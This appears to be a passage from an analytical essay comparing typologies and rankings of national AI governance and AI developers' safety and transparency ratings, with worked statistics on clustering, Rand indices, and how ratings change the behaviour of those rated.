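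The index measures how similar two groupings are, not which is better, and two similar groupings could share the same mistake. With few cases, the index can also change sharply after a small change in the scores. A one-point change on one pillar accounts for the difference between the first and second rows of the table.

### What happened to the three welfare regimes

In *The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism* (1990), the sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen sorted rich countries into liberal, conservative and social democratic welfare regimes. One of his main measures was decommodification, the degree to which people can maintain a living without depending on the market. He scored 18 countries on their pensions, sickness benefits and unemployment benefits, and gave extra weight to how much of a worker's income the benefits replaced. His types therefore rested partly on a weighted composite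 index.

Esping-Andersen's scores ran from 13.0 for Australia to 39.1 for Sweden, and he divided the countries into three groups of six. Only 0.7 points separated the United Kingdom (23.4), in the lowest group, from Italy (24.1), in the middle one. The largest gap, from 32.4 for Belgium and the Netherlands to 38.1 for Denmark, fell inside the highest group. A researcher looking only for natural breaks in the scores would have drawn different lines, but Esping-Andersen also had historical and political reasons for his regimes.

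Later researchers reclassified several countries, and *Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism or More?* (Arts and Gelissen, 2002) reviews their work. Some put Italy in a separate southern or Mediterranean type. Castles and Mitchell took Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom out of the liberal type because these countries had redistributed income in ways that a measure of benefits can miss. Others objected that the scheme neglected the unpaid work of women, for whom independence from the family may matter as much as independence from the market.

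Most of these changes came from adding or replacing dimensions, the same problem of scope that makes ESG ratings diverge. Arts and Gelissen concluded that real welfare states are usually hybrids and that research had not settled how many types there are, but they still thought the typologies were worth using and improving. That seems right, because the three regimes gave researchers shared questions about why countries differ, even though they could still dispute which countries belonged to each type.

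### Democracy as a scale and as a class

Researchers who study political regimes have long used both continuous scores and classes. Seawright and Collier distinguish, among other approaches, a tradition built on Stevens's scale types from one that uses statistical models to estimate a hidden "true" level of democracy from several indicators. The V-Dem project in Gothenburg combines elements of both. It uses expert judgements to estimate indices that run from 0 to 1, then uses those indices to sort countries into four types, in a classification it calls Regimes of the World.

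A closed autocracy has no real multiparty elections for its leader or legislature. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but they fall short of democratic standards. An electoral democracy must score above 0.5 on the electoral democracy index and hold sufficiently free, fair and competitive elections. A liberal democracy must also score above 0.8 on an index of liberal institutions and meet separate standards for access to justice and transparent laws. These extra conditions prevent a country from making up for unfair elections with, say, a free press.

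A change in a country's type doesn't show how far its score has moved. A country whose score falls from 0.51 to 0.49 becomes an autocracy, while one whose score falls from 0.49 to 0.30, almost ten times as far, may remain in the same type. V-Dem reduces this problem by estimating the uncertainty of its scores and marking countries whose uncertainty range crosses into a neighbouring type.

A dimension can also stop being useful. In 1971, Robert Dahl classified political systems partly by how many people could take part, which mattered because his history included periods before universal suffrage. Coppedge and Reinicke dropped that dimension from their classification of countries in 1985 because nearly all had universal suffrage by then. Collier and colleagues report that a later study restored it with a finer measure. Similarly, having a national AI strategy may no longer distinguish countries,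 since all 40 in the AGILE Index now have one, but what those strategies commit governments to still could.

### Objections and replies

Quantitative researchers have often regarded types as a crude substitute for measurement. Collier and colleagues quote the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan's complaint about his field's "addiction to typology", and note that King, Keohane and Verba, in an influential textbook, accepted typologies only as temporary aids to collecting data. Sorting countries into types does discard information. If any law that places duties on developers counts as binding, a country that requires one annual report falls into the same type as a country that can suspend a service.

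Collier and colleagues answer that finer scales contain more information only if their assumptions hold, and many social attributes may not come in equal units. Quantitative researchers also often use classes as variables in regressions, and most social science experiments compare separate treatments. Lazarsfeld and Barton had already rejected the choice between exact scales and guesswork, calling it a "false assumption" that science can use only "one particular kind of device", a scale with equal intervals and a zero point (quoted in Mohr and Ghaziani 2014).

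These replies justify using types in general, but they don't justify any particular cut-off. The best justification for a cut-off is that something changes in practice at that threshold, such as a regulator gaining the power to stop a release. A cut-off at the average score is easier to apply, but it gives little information about how the regimes work and changes whenever the sample changes.

Cases that change type pose less difficulty than critics suggest, provided the typology dates its classifications. Collier and colleagues describe how European parties shifted from relying on many small donors to seeking money from varied sources and later to state funding, and how researchers added types to follow the change. Bennett and Elman distinguish typologies that only record such changes from those that also explain them. Governments can rewrite AI rules within months, so even a record is useful,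 but it should distinguish a new law from a new interpretation of the old one.

Labels are harder to defend because, as with BCG's "AI Pioneers", they can add praise or blame that the dimensions may not support. When V-Dem reported in 2021 that India had changed from an electoral democracy to an electoral autocracy, the label attracted far more attention than the underlying scores. Elman also warns of reification, which means treating a type as a real thing that causes a country's behaviour. For example, it is circular to say that Ireland divides enforcement because it has a "dispersed regime", since Ireland was assigned to that type because it divides enforcement. Names that repeat the values, such as "binding and dispersed", carry less of this risk, although Collier and colleagues prefer a more distinctive concept where one is available.

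### Where the weights come back

A typology built on explicit rules doesn't require weighing one dimension against another, such as deciding how much central enforcement makes up for voluntary rules. But leaving out a dimension has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. For example, if the two-by-two table used checks before release instead of central enforcement, China and Ireland would move into the same cell, because both have binding rules that apply before some products reach the market.

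Cluster analysis weights dimensions through its distance measure, so scaling and double counting affect the result as they do in an average. Doubling the scale of one dimension quadruples its contribution to the squared distance. Fuzzy sets have no such weights, but their anchors determine how large a change in the law must be to count as a change in membership.

Moving a cut-off reclassifies only the cases between the old line and the new one, while changing the weights can reverse the order of any two cases that each score higher than the other on at least one indicator. The effect of cut-offs is therefore easier to check. A researcher can move each cut-off a little, list the countries that change type, and report the adjusted Rand index between the old and new groupings. Publishing the scores alongside the types, as V-Dem does, lets readers who disagree with a cut-off choose their own.

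## What types of AI governance have been found, and do they hold up?

The best-known typology of digital regulation sorts the three largest digital powers by the principle behind their rules. Bradford (2024), in *Digital Empires*, calls the American model market-driven, the Chinese one state-driven and the European one rights-driven. The book covers the digital economy as a whole, but commentators on AI often use the same three models to describe AI governance worldwide.

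### The case for three models

In Bradford's account, the United States protects free speech and incentives to innovate, and expects government to step in mainly for national security. China's government uses technology to promote growth and keep the Communist Party in control, and Chinese tech companies have carried out surveillance for the government. The EU regulates to protect fundamental rights and democratic institutions and to spread the benefits of the digital economy fairly.

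Bradford concedes that each model contains parts of the other two. For example, the United States sometimes overrides market interests, and the Chinese state doesn't control everything. She claims that when governments' goals conflict, the United States tends to limit intervention, China protects the government's interests, and the EU puts citizens' rights first. A researcher could in principle test this by listing decisions in which these goals conflicted and counting how often each government chose the one she predicts.

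Bradford also argues that the three powers export their models and bring other countries under their influence. Her *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire* describes three channels: American companies, Chinese infrastructure and European rules. For example, a Chinese state bank lent Pakistan $124.7 million and waived most of the interest after Pakistan agreed to use the Chinese company Huawei as its 5G supplier. Without this second claim, the models would describe only three jurisdictions.

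Tuchtfeld (2025), in *It's Worth to Look Beyond the Empires*, challenges both claims. He thinks the United States is developing an "odd variant" of the state-driven model, in which tech companies anticipate the president's wishes without legal coercion. He also points to countries that don't fit any orbit. In Brazil, the supreme court took the lead in regulating social media and banned X when it ignored orders to remove content. India built a public system of open standards for digital identity and payments, which projects in Germany and the EU now use as a reference point, so a country outside the "empires" can also influence one.

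The American model is hard to test on AI because it makes an exception for national security. The order to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 was a very direct intervention in the market, but it is consistent with Bradford's model if the reason was security. As more AI policy becomes security policy, the exception can cover more American intervention that would otherwise count against the model.

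Some typologies add a group for the remaining countries. CERRE maps the United States, China, the EU and the "middle powers", but "middle powers" describes how much power those countries have rather than how they govern AI.

### Do national strategies fall into three blocs?

Antoine and Chalmers argue in *How countries write their AI futures* (LSE Business Review, 2026) that the three labels describe different kinds of things. "Innovation-led" describes what the United States wants AI to deliver, "regulation-led" describes how the EU wants to govern it, and "state-led" describes a bit of both. These are separate choices, so a government could want both rapid growth and strict rules.

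To see how governments combine the answers, they scored the latest national AI strategies of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The strategies came from x.Machina, a platform they co-founded. They scored the content instead of counting keywords, so two countries can score similarly even if their strategies use different words. Clustering the countries by these scores produced four groups.

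| Cluster | Countries that the article names |
|---|---|
| Growth-oriented (climate and data) | United States, United Kingdom, Ireland, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Italy, Sweden, Bangladesh, Brazil, Colombia, Ethiopia, Moldova |
| Balanced (ethics and regulation) | France, Germany, Canada, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Balanced (economic and public) | China, Argentina, Estonia, Greece, India, Japan, Lithuania, Peru, Singapore |
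| Low-salience (ethics and regulation) | Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

None of the clusters looks like a political bloc. China is grouped with India and Japan, and the United States with Sweden and Ethiopia. The 13 EU members in the table are spread over all four clusters, and 20 of their 78 possible pairs (26%) share a cluster. The figure for all 36 countries in the table is also 26% (165 of 630 pairs), so shared EU membership doesn't help predict whether two countries' strategies are alike. However, the table includes only countries that the article names as examples, and the result could differ for the full 56.

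The clusters are more convincing than the two scales that Antoine and Chalmers use to draw their map. One scale, governance orientation, contrasts language about ethics and regulation with language about growth and innovation. The other, functional emphasis, adds up language about growth, innovation, public services and data infrastructure. Growth and innovation count toward both scales, so a government that adds a chapter on innovation moves along both. The first scale also puts a way of governing at one end and a goal at the other, which is the confusion they criticize in the three-model story. The clusters avoid this problem because they are based on all eight themes.

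Earlier text analyses found that countries grouped more by region. Researchers coded 31 strategies from 2017 to 2021 and sorted the countries by whether they emphasized development, control or promotion of AI. Those that emphasized control were mostly EU members, along with Norway, Mexico and Uruguay. China, Japan, South Korea, Russia and several formerly communist European countries emphasized development, in which the state chooses the direction. The United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, India and Singapore were among those that emphasized promotion, in which the state mostly supports private companies.

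To make this grouping, the researchers first recorded which of 13 government functions each strategy mentioned and assigned the functions to the three themes. They then ran a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and averaged the shares that the two methods gave each theme. Lithuania got 27% for development, 34.5% for control and 37.5% for promotion, so it was classed as promotion by a margin of three percentage points. The researchers chose three topics partly because larger numbers of topics were harder to interpret, so the texts alone didn't show that there are exactly three types.

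*The AI Wardrobe*, another study based on topic models, reports that countries in familiar clusters and regions have similar policies. The difference from the 2026 result may be partly due to the method. A topic model groups texts by shared vocabulary, so it will tend to group governments that borrow phrases from the same EU documents, even if their priorities differ. Governments have also replaced many of the older strategies. In the topic model of the 31 strategies, the control topic made up more than 70% of the texts of Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Estonia, but by 2026 these four countries were in three different clusters.

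The Stimson Center compared 54 government AI strategies by how thoroughly they cover each subject and what resources they commit to it. The EU has the most depth in data governance and ethics, which supports Bradford's description of it. The United States and China, though supposedly opposites, both have depth in basic research.

### What a strategy leaves out

A strategy describes a government's plans and may include little about the rules that companies have to follow. All 13 EU members in the table are subject to the AI Act. Because their main AI rules come from the EU, they have less reason to cover regulation in their own strategies and might write mostly about growth instead. The spread of EU members over four clusters is therefore good evidence against a common European agenda for what AI should deliver, but weak evidence against a common European way of regulating it.

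A country's strategy can also give a different impression from its institutions. Singapore's strategy is in a cluster that doesn't lean strongly towards ethics and regulation, but Clingendael's *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026) describes Singapore as strongly emphasizing safety, standards and guidelines. France's strategy is in the cluster that gives more weight to regulation, but the cluster doesn't show which body a company would deal with. According to Clingendael, France has no central structure for AI governance and spreads the work across existing bodies.

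A country's classification can depend on which document the researcher picks. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 Action Plan for the United States. They note that the shorter legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere on the map. They see this as part of their point, since strategies are texts written for particular purposes at particular moments. That is reasonable, but if a second official document from the same government, less than a year later, changes the country's type, then the type describes the document rather than the country.

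### Four ideal types and the length of a strategy

In *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022) derived four ideal types from theory instead of using an algorithm to find groups. Each type combines strong or weak state intervention with a focus on either mainly promoting AI or mainly controlling its risks.

| | Mainly promotes AI | Mainly controls risks |
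|---|---|---|
| **Strong intervention** | Entrepreneurial state | Regulatory state |
| **Weak intervention** | Market-oriented state | Self-regulation-promoting state |

They then coded 1,829 policy measures in the strategies of 22 countries and the EU by the instrument used, such as public investment, direct regulation or voluntary labels. For each type, they set out in advance which instruments they expected to be common or rare. They expected an entrepreneurial state, for example, to invest a lot of public money and build networks, and a regulatory state to pass laws and create oversight bodies. Fuzzy-set scores show how closely each strategy fits each type, and a score above 0.5 means the strategy is more in the type than out of it.

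| | Entrepreneurial | Market-oriented | Regulatory | Self-regulation-promoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| China | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| European Union | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Germany | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Sweden | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Russia | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

The American and Chinese scores roughly match Bradford's models, although Russia fits the market-oriented type better than the United States does. The EU barely fits the regulatory type, and China fits it much better. Yet the EU went on to adopt the AI Act, which is another sign that a strategy can differ greatly from the law.

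Only four of the 23 strategies fit a single type. Ten fit both the entrepreneurial and the regulatory type, so governments that plan to promote AI heavily also tend to plan to regulate it. Djeffal and colleagues conclude that governments differ mainly in how strongly they intervene. If they are right, whether a government favors innovation or regulation is a poor basis for comparison.

But the division may partly reflect how long the strategies are. Djeffal and colleagues describe the entrepreneurial and regulatory types by above-average numbers of certain measures, so a strategy that lists more measures of every kind is more likely to qualify. They single out six countries as very active, with between 101 and 219 measures each: China, Japan, Hungary, South Korea, the Czech Republic and Cyprus. All six fit the entrepreneurial type. Austria, Sweden and France, with 10, 21 and 21 measures,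 all fit the two types with weak intervention. A low count may reflect a government's preference for leaving things to the market, or only the length of its document.

To assess public responsibility, Djeffal and colleagues counted measures that protect rights, involve the people affected or use AI to serve social values. Entrepreneurial and regulatory strategies had more of these measures in absolute numbers, but the relationship almost disappeared when the measures were counted as a share of all measures in each strategy. The researchers therefore treat responsibility as largely independent of type. Responsibility also does not distinguish a European type in these documents, because EU members are at both ends of the scale. Germany and Lithuania have some of the highest shares of responsible measures, while Estonia, Hungary and Cyprus are below average.

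### Types that restate a level

A type adds nothing to a ranking if a reader could work out the type from the total score. *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023), written for the Brookings Institution, rated 34 strategies as high, medium or low on six elements: data management, management of algorithms, AI governance, capacity development, industry and public services. The United States was high on all six and Canada was low on all six. A chart arranges the countries between them from most to least, which is essentially a ranking by how much the strategies cover.

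The labels "high" and "medium" can describe different policies rather than different amounts of the same policy. On data management, the "high" countries exchange data at home, protect privacy and security, and avoid sharing data with other nations. The "medium" countries share data abroad but pay little attention to security. An overall level would also hide the fact that China is low on managing algorithms but high on AI governance.

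Six elements with three possible values each allow 3⁶ = 729 profiles. The 34 countries have 31 different profiles, and the only identical pairs are Belgium and the United Kingdom, France and Serbia, and Sweden and the United Arab Emirates. The profiles are therefore useful for describing individual countries, but they don't provide a short list of types.

Denford and colleagues also checked whether the clusters were related to results in the Global AI Index, which measures countries' AI capacity. They found, for example, that countries close to the "low" profile for public services did worse on research and commercial activity. Six elements, three profiles and the index's seven sub-pillars allow 126 such correlations. If they tested all of them, about six would look significant at the 5% level by chance, so the few links they report need confirmation with new data. They are careful about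 what they infer from the strategies, and note that the American one is complete but may not be equally good throughout.

The AGILE Index has types of both kinds. Zeng and colleagues sorted their 40 countries in 2025 by their scores on the index's four pillars:

- **All-round Leaders**, such as the United States, China, Singapore and the United Kingdom, score high on all four.
- **Governance Overachievers**, such as France, South Korea and Canada, have a strong governance environment and many instruments but lag in AI development and effectiveness.
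- **Governance Shortfallers**, such as Ireland, Israel and New Zealand, have fast-developing AI sectors but fewer governance instruments than their development calls for.
- **Foundation Seekers**, such as India and South Africa, score lower on all four, especially on development and instruments.

The labels "All-round Leaders" and "Foundation Seekers" mostly reflect whether a country's total score is high or low. Knowing that Foundation Seekers are weak in development and instruments adds little, because the 40 countries differ most on these two pillars. Scores range from 9.2 to 94.2 on development and from 10.7 to 99.9 on instruments, so a country with a low total is likely to be weak on both.

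The other two types, Overachiever and Shortfaller, describe a mismatch between governance and development. The ranking leaves this out because an Overachiever and a Shortfaller can have the same total.

The countries' types are harder to check than their scores. The methodology appendix explains how Zeng and colleagues calculate the pillars but gives no rule for turning them into types, such as how large a gap makes a country a Shortfaller. Without that rule, Ireland's type is hard to explain. Ireland gets the same credit as France for the EU's AI Act, so their different types must come from other instruments or from their levels of development. Yet Oxford Insights gives Ireland its highest governance score. Ireland may have good governance but even faster AI development, or the two indices may use different measures of governance.

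### Ten countries in two groupings

If types of governance are real, groupings based on different evidence should agree to some extent. In their texts, Zeng et al. and Antoine and Chalmers both name a type for ten countries.

| Country | AGILE type (2025) | Strategy cluster (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | All-round Leader | Growth-oriented |
| United Kingdom | All-round Leader | Growth-oriented |
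| China | All-round Leader | Balanced (economic and public) |
| Singapore | All-round Leader | Balanced (economic and public) |
| France | Governance Overachiever | Balanced (ethics and regulation) |
| South Korea | Governance Overachiever | Balanced (ethics and regulation) |
| Canada | Governance Overachiever | Balanced (ethics and regulation) |
| Ireland | Governance Shortfaller | Growth-oriented |
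| New Zealand | Governance Shortfaller | Balanced (ethics and regulation) |
| India | Foundation Seeker | Balanced (economic and public) |

The ten countries make 45 pairs for the adjusted Rand index. AGILE's groups have 4, 3, 2 and 1 members, so 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 10 pairs share a type. The strategy clusters have 3, 4 and 3 members, so 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 pairs share a cluster.

Five pairs are together in both: the United States and the United Kingdom, China and Singapore, and the three pairs among France, South Korea and Canada. Chance alone would give 10 × 12/45, or 2.67. The index is therefore

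(5 − 2.67) / (11 − 2.67) = 0.28

where 11 is the average of 10 and 12.

This agreement is weak and depends entirely on France, South Korea and Canada. Without them, two pairs coincide among the remaining seven countries, which is the number expected by chance, so the index falls to zero. Even with all ten countries, shuffling the strategy clusters at random would produce five or more coinciding pairs about 8% of the time.

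The ten countries aren't a proper sample either. Both teams named them as examples, so they are probably clearer cases than the rest, and they are a small part of the 40 and 56 countries that the teams studied. The index for all the countries in both datasets could be much higher or lower.

Only two of the six pairs of All-round Leaders share a strategy cluster. This makes sense, because countries can reach a high total in different ways, and the United States and China want different things from AI. All three pairs of Overachievers share a cluster, and its emphasis on ethics and regulation fits the AGILE description of Overachievers as countries with plenty of governance instruments. The only pair of Shortfallers, Ireland and New Zealand, is split between clusters. Overachievers and Shortfallers, the types that describe the shape of a country's scores, therefore matched the clusters somewhat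 better than All-round Leaders did, with three of four pairs sharing a cluster against two of six, but a single country could reverse this.

The two groupings can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. AGILE scores institutions, research and public opinion, while the strategy clusters describe what governments choose to write about. A country's AGILE type therefore won't necessarily predict its priorities.

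### Do AI developers form types?

When the Future of Life Institute released the previous edition of its AI Safety Index in December 2025, The American Bazaar reported that one of its investigators, Sabina Nong, saw "two clusters of companies in terms of their safety promises and practices". She placed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the lead, in that order, and five other companies "on the next tier". Tiers group companies by level, so they are not types unless each also has a pattern of its own.

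The July 2026 grades show the same break. Google DeepMind's overall score is 0.69 points above Meta's, the largest gap between adjacent developers in the ranking. The next largest, 0.44, separates Meta from Z.ai, so one could also make Meta a tier of its own.

To test for types, one can split the squared distance between two companies' grades in the six domains into a level part and a shape part:

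distance² = 6 × (difference between their means)² + distance² after subtracting each company's own mean

OpenAI and xAI, for example, average 2.10 and 0.45 grade points. The squared distance between their grades is 16.8, of which 16.3 (6 × 1.65²) comes from the difference in level and only 0.5 from the difference in shape. xAI's grades therefore look much like OpenAI's moved down the scale. Across all 36 pairs of the nine companies, level accounts for 86% of the squared distance.

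The two clusters disappear when each company's mean grade is subtracted from its grades. With the original grades, every company's nearest neighbour is in its own tier. After the subtraction, the nearest neighbour of both Meta and xAI is OpenAI, which is in the other tier. Nong's clusters are therefore tiers of higher and lower average grades, at least in the later grades.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are the one pair whose pattern of grades stands out, because both do much better on Current Harms than expected from their other grades. But two companies are too few to establish a type, and the rounding of low grades makes the weakest companies' patterns unreliable.

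Sorting companies by both promises and practices, the two things Nong mentions, doesn't produce many types either. If C− or better counts as high for Safety Frameworks and Risk Assessment, the three leaders are high on both and five companies are low on both. Only Meta is mixed, with a C− for its framework and a D+ for its assessments. If the cutoff is D, only xAI is mixed.

SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks leave more room for types, since level accounts for only 67% of the squared distance among its twelve companies. Grouping the companies by their highest score gives three patterns:

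| Strongest part of the framework | Companies, with their overall rank |
|---|---|
| Finding risks (identifying or analysing) | Meta (4), xAI (8), Magic (10) |
| Treating risks | OpenAI (2), Google DeepMind (5), Microsoft (6), Amazon (7), Cohere (12) |
| Governing risks | Anthropic (1), G42 (3), NVIDIA (9), Naver (11) |

These groups don't follow the order of the ranking, and they could be useful to a regulator. Meta, xAI and Magic, for example, have all put more effort into describing dangers than into saying what they would do about them, regardless of their overall scores.

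No company changes group under one reasonable check, which subtracts each dimension's twelve-company average from the scores in case some dimensions are easier to score well on. But dividing each score by the peer ceiling moves three companies. Anthropic's strongest area becomes treating risks, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind move to finding risks. All three are among the five highest-ranked companies, so the typology is least stable for some of the developers that readers are most likely to look up.

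## How do rankings and profiles affect the rated and the reader?

Most publishers of ratings want to change the conduct they measure, and a rating can do this whether or not it measures well. The Future of Life Institute aims to create "reputational pressure" on AI companies to counter the rewards for putting profit before safety. When the first Foundation Model Transparency Index came out, Rishi Bommasani, one of its leaders, hoped that comparison with competitors would motivate companies to disclose more, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023).

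### The case for one number

Ratings and rankings are especially good at catching attention, according to the political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons. A reader can take in a single score in seconds and repeat it to someone else. In *Introduction: The Power of Global Performance Indicators* (2019), Kelley and Simmons study the ratings and rankings of states that organizations publish regularly. They argue that these indicators frame issues, extend their creators' authority and, most importantly, make governments worry about their reputations by repeatedly comparing them.

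The pressure on those rated often comes from third parties. A finance minister may not care what a rater thinks, but will care if investors or voters read the rating. A low grade could affect an AI company in the same way, through its customers, recruits or regulators.

One well-studied case is the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which sorts countries into tiers by their efforts to stop it and puts some on a watch list. Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by number*, found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime, a main aim of the US policy, if the report covered them, and also if they were on the watch list. *From Scrutiny to Shame* (2012), a working paper on the same case, found that states responded faster to harsher grades and reacted when their grade first fell below a threshold. The US also ties the report to economic assistance, so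 the analysis controlled for aid and sanctions. Aid strengthened the effect of shaming, but scrutiny and shaming each also had an independent effect.

This is good evidence that public grading can change laws, although the State Department didn't choose countries at random, and some with serious trafficking problems might have legislated anyway. A new law may also achieve little if the police don't enforce it. The finding isn't specific to rankings, because the report sorts countries into a few ordered tiers without ranking them individually, and simply appearing in it made a difference.

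The World Bank's Doing Business report published a full ranking of up to 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a firm. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) argue that the ranking gave the Bank considerable influence over business rules worldwide. Their media analysis and observational data link it to regulatory changes, and a survey experiment showed that it shaped professional investors' views of where to invest. In India, several agencies worked together to improve the country's position. The Bank had no explicit mandate over regulation, but Doshi and colleagues found that its ranking dominated the market for such indicators. The study provides stronger evidence that governments changed their rules than that the new rules were better.

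### How law schools adapted to a ranking

People often change their behaviour because someone is measuring it, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder call reactivity. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), they interviewed staff at American law schools about the yearly ranking in *U.S. News & World Report*. Schools spent more on scholarships for applicants with high test scores and on brochures for the people who filled in the magazine's reputation survey. Some moved students with lower scores into part-time programmes, which the magazine did not count at the time. Others briefly hired their own graduates to count them as employed.

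A ranking can also widen small differences. If a school falls a few places by chance, stronger applicants may go elsewhere, which lowers its score the next year. Espeland and Sauder describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

*Strength in Numbers?* (2006) compares law schools with business schools, which several publications rank by different methods. A business school that does badly in one ranking can point to another, so no single publisher has as much power over it as over a law school. AI developers also face several ratings. This limits the harm a bad measure can do, but it also makes it easier for a company with a low grade to dismiss a sound rating.

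### How Doing Business ended

A single rank increases the reward for manipulation, because altering a few figures can change the one result that people quote. The World Bank ended Doing Business in September 2021 after reviews found irregularities in the data for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. The alterations had raised China's score by less than one point out of 100, but correcting them moved it from 78th to 85th.

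The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the Bank, attributed the changes for China to pressure from the Bank's leadership, which was seeking more capital from member states at the time. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time of the changes, rejected the findings about her role.

Ranks can also move without any manipulation. Paul Romer, a former chief economist of the World Bank, complained that Chile's rank had moved because the method kept changing, though the country's laws and policies had barely changed. To illustrate his point, the Oakland Institute's *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings* compares the official rankings from 2006 to 2018 with rankings recalculated using a fixed set of countries and a fixed method.

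Doing Business had a "reform simulator" that showed governments how to improve their rank, for example by cutting corporate taxes, according to a critical column in Thought Leader. The Future of Life Institute's website similarly lists ways for each company to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek all get the same three recommendations: publish a safety framework and governance structure, do proactive safety research, and establish and publicize a whistleblowing policy. The companies could largely meet two of the three with documents alone.

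The advice to OpenAI is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. It includes removing the power of the company's leaders to override its safety advisory group, and evaluating the risks of internal use before a model is widely used inside the company. Telling companies how to score better is reasonable if each step would help even when a company takes it only to improve its grade. A whistleblowing policy meets this condition if employees can rely on it and the company doesn't punish them for using it.

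### Did AI developers become more transparent?

The three editions of the transparency index offer some evidence of how AI developers respond to being rated. In 2023, the team searched for public information on ten companies, which scored 37 out of 100 on average. In 2024, it kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to write their own reports. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58.

Much of that improvement came from the new procedure, but it was also real, since companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Reactivity is less of a problem here than for the law schools, because a company that discloses more to raise its score has become more transparent.

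Some disclosures weren't useful, however. A company could earn a point with a vague statement, such as that its model was capable of "text generation". Wan and colleagues therefore raised the standard for 2025. They wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 from the old ones and kept only nine unchanged.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported that the average then fell to just under 41. Both the set of companies and the indicators had changed, but nine companies have scores for both years.

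| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

The nine companies scored in both years averaged 55.3 in 2024 and 49.2 in 2025, a fall of about six points. The overall average fell by 17 points, so roughly two thirds of the decline came from scoring different companies. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

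Anthropic and Mistral also stopped writing their own reports, which tends to lower a company's score. The average of the other seven fell only from 56 to 54 because IBM and Writer gained a combined 47 points, while the other five lost a combined 60.

The remaining changes mix stricter indicators with real changes in conduct. The best evidence of a real decline comes from comparing a company's disclosures on the same item in both years. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Several companies became less open, but the fall in the average greatly exaggerates how much the industry changed.

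The index may still have prompted useful disclosures in 2025. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that made security commitments to the Biden administration had published nothing about protecting their models from theft. Wan and colleagues found such information for eight of the 13 companies they studied, and credit the index with prompting some of it.

After the team sent out its initial results in 2025, companies clarified or added to their disclosures, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points, more than the six points separating Google from OpenAI. IBM formatted almost every disclosure like the team's own examples. This makes its report easier to check but suggests that part of a high score comes from learning what the raters want.

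### Why large developers sit in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Wan and colleagues say that all five rank fourth to eighth, in the exact middle of the index. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a particularly low score but have little incentive to earn a high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

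The pattern is slightly less consistent than they describe. Their paper gives two different scores for both Anthropic (43 and 46) and Meta (28 and 31), and only the higher ones produce the published average of 40.69. With those scores, DeepSeek, which isn't a member, ranks eighth with 32 points and Meta ninth.

The explanation is still plausible and resembles the finding that governments react when their trafficking grade first drops below a threshold. But the companies have other reasons to withhold information. Google says details of the computing power it uses could help competitors work out its methods. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses may have more to gain from openness, since their customers take on some of the risk and want to know how the supplier built the model. A ranking may therefore put pressure on companies near the bottom but give those in the middle little reason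 to improve their position.

### Has the AI Safety Index changed companies?

The main claim that the Future of Life Institute's survey affects the companies it covers comes from the institute itself. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Axios in July 2026 that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions and that more than half of the companies had taken part. However, the number was the same as in the previous edition, when five of eight companies answered (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*).

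The five companies weren't the same, though. In December 2025, Meta was the only American company that didn't answer. In 2026, Meta answered and xAI didn't. Answering earns credit and gives reviewers more evidence, so this change may explain part of Meta's rise in the ranking and xAI's fall. But Meta also published a more detailed safety framework, and we can't separate the effects of the two from a single case.

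A ranking also can't show a decline that the leading companies share. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development, yet the first three kept their places and Meta rose two. Letter grades can show such a decline because they don't depend on other companies' results. For example, OpenAI stayed second, but its overall grade fell from C+ to C.

### What news reports passed on

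Many people learn about a rating from the press, so a detailed profile helps them only if journalists report it. Four articles on the July 2026 edition all gave overall results, but only one included many of the domain grades.

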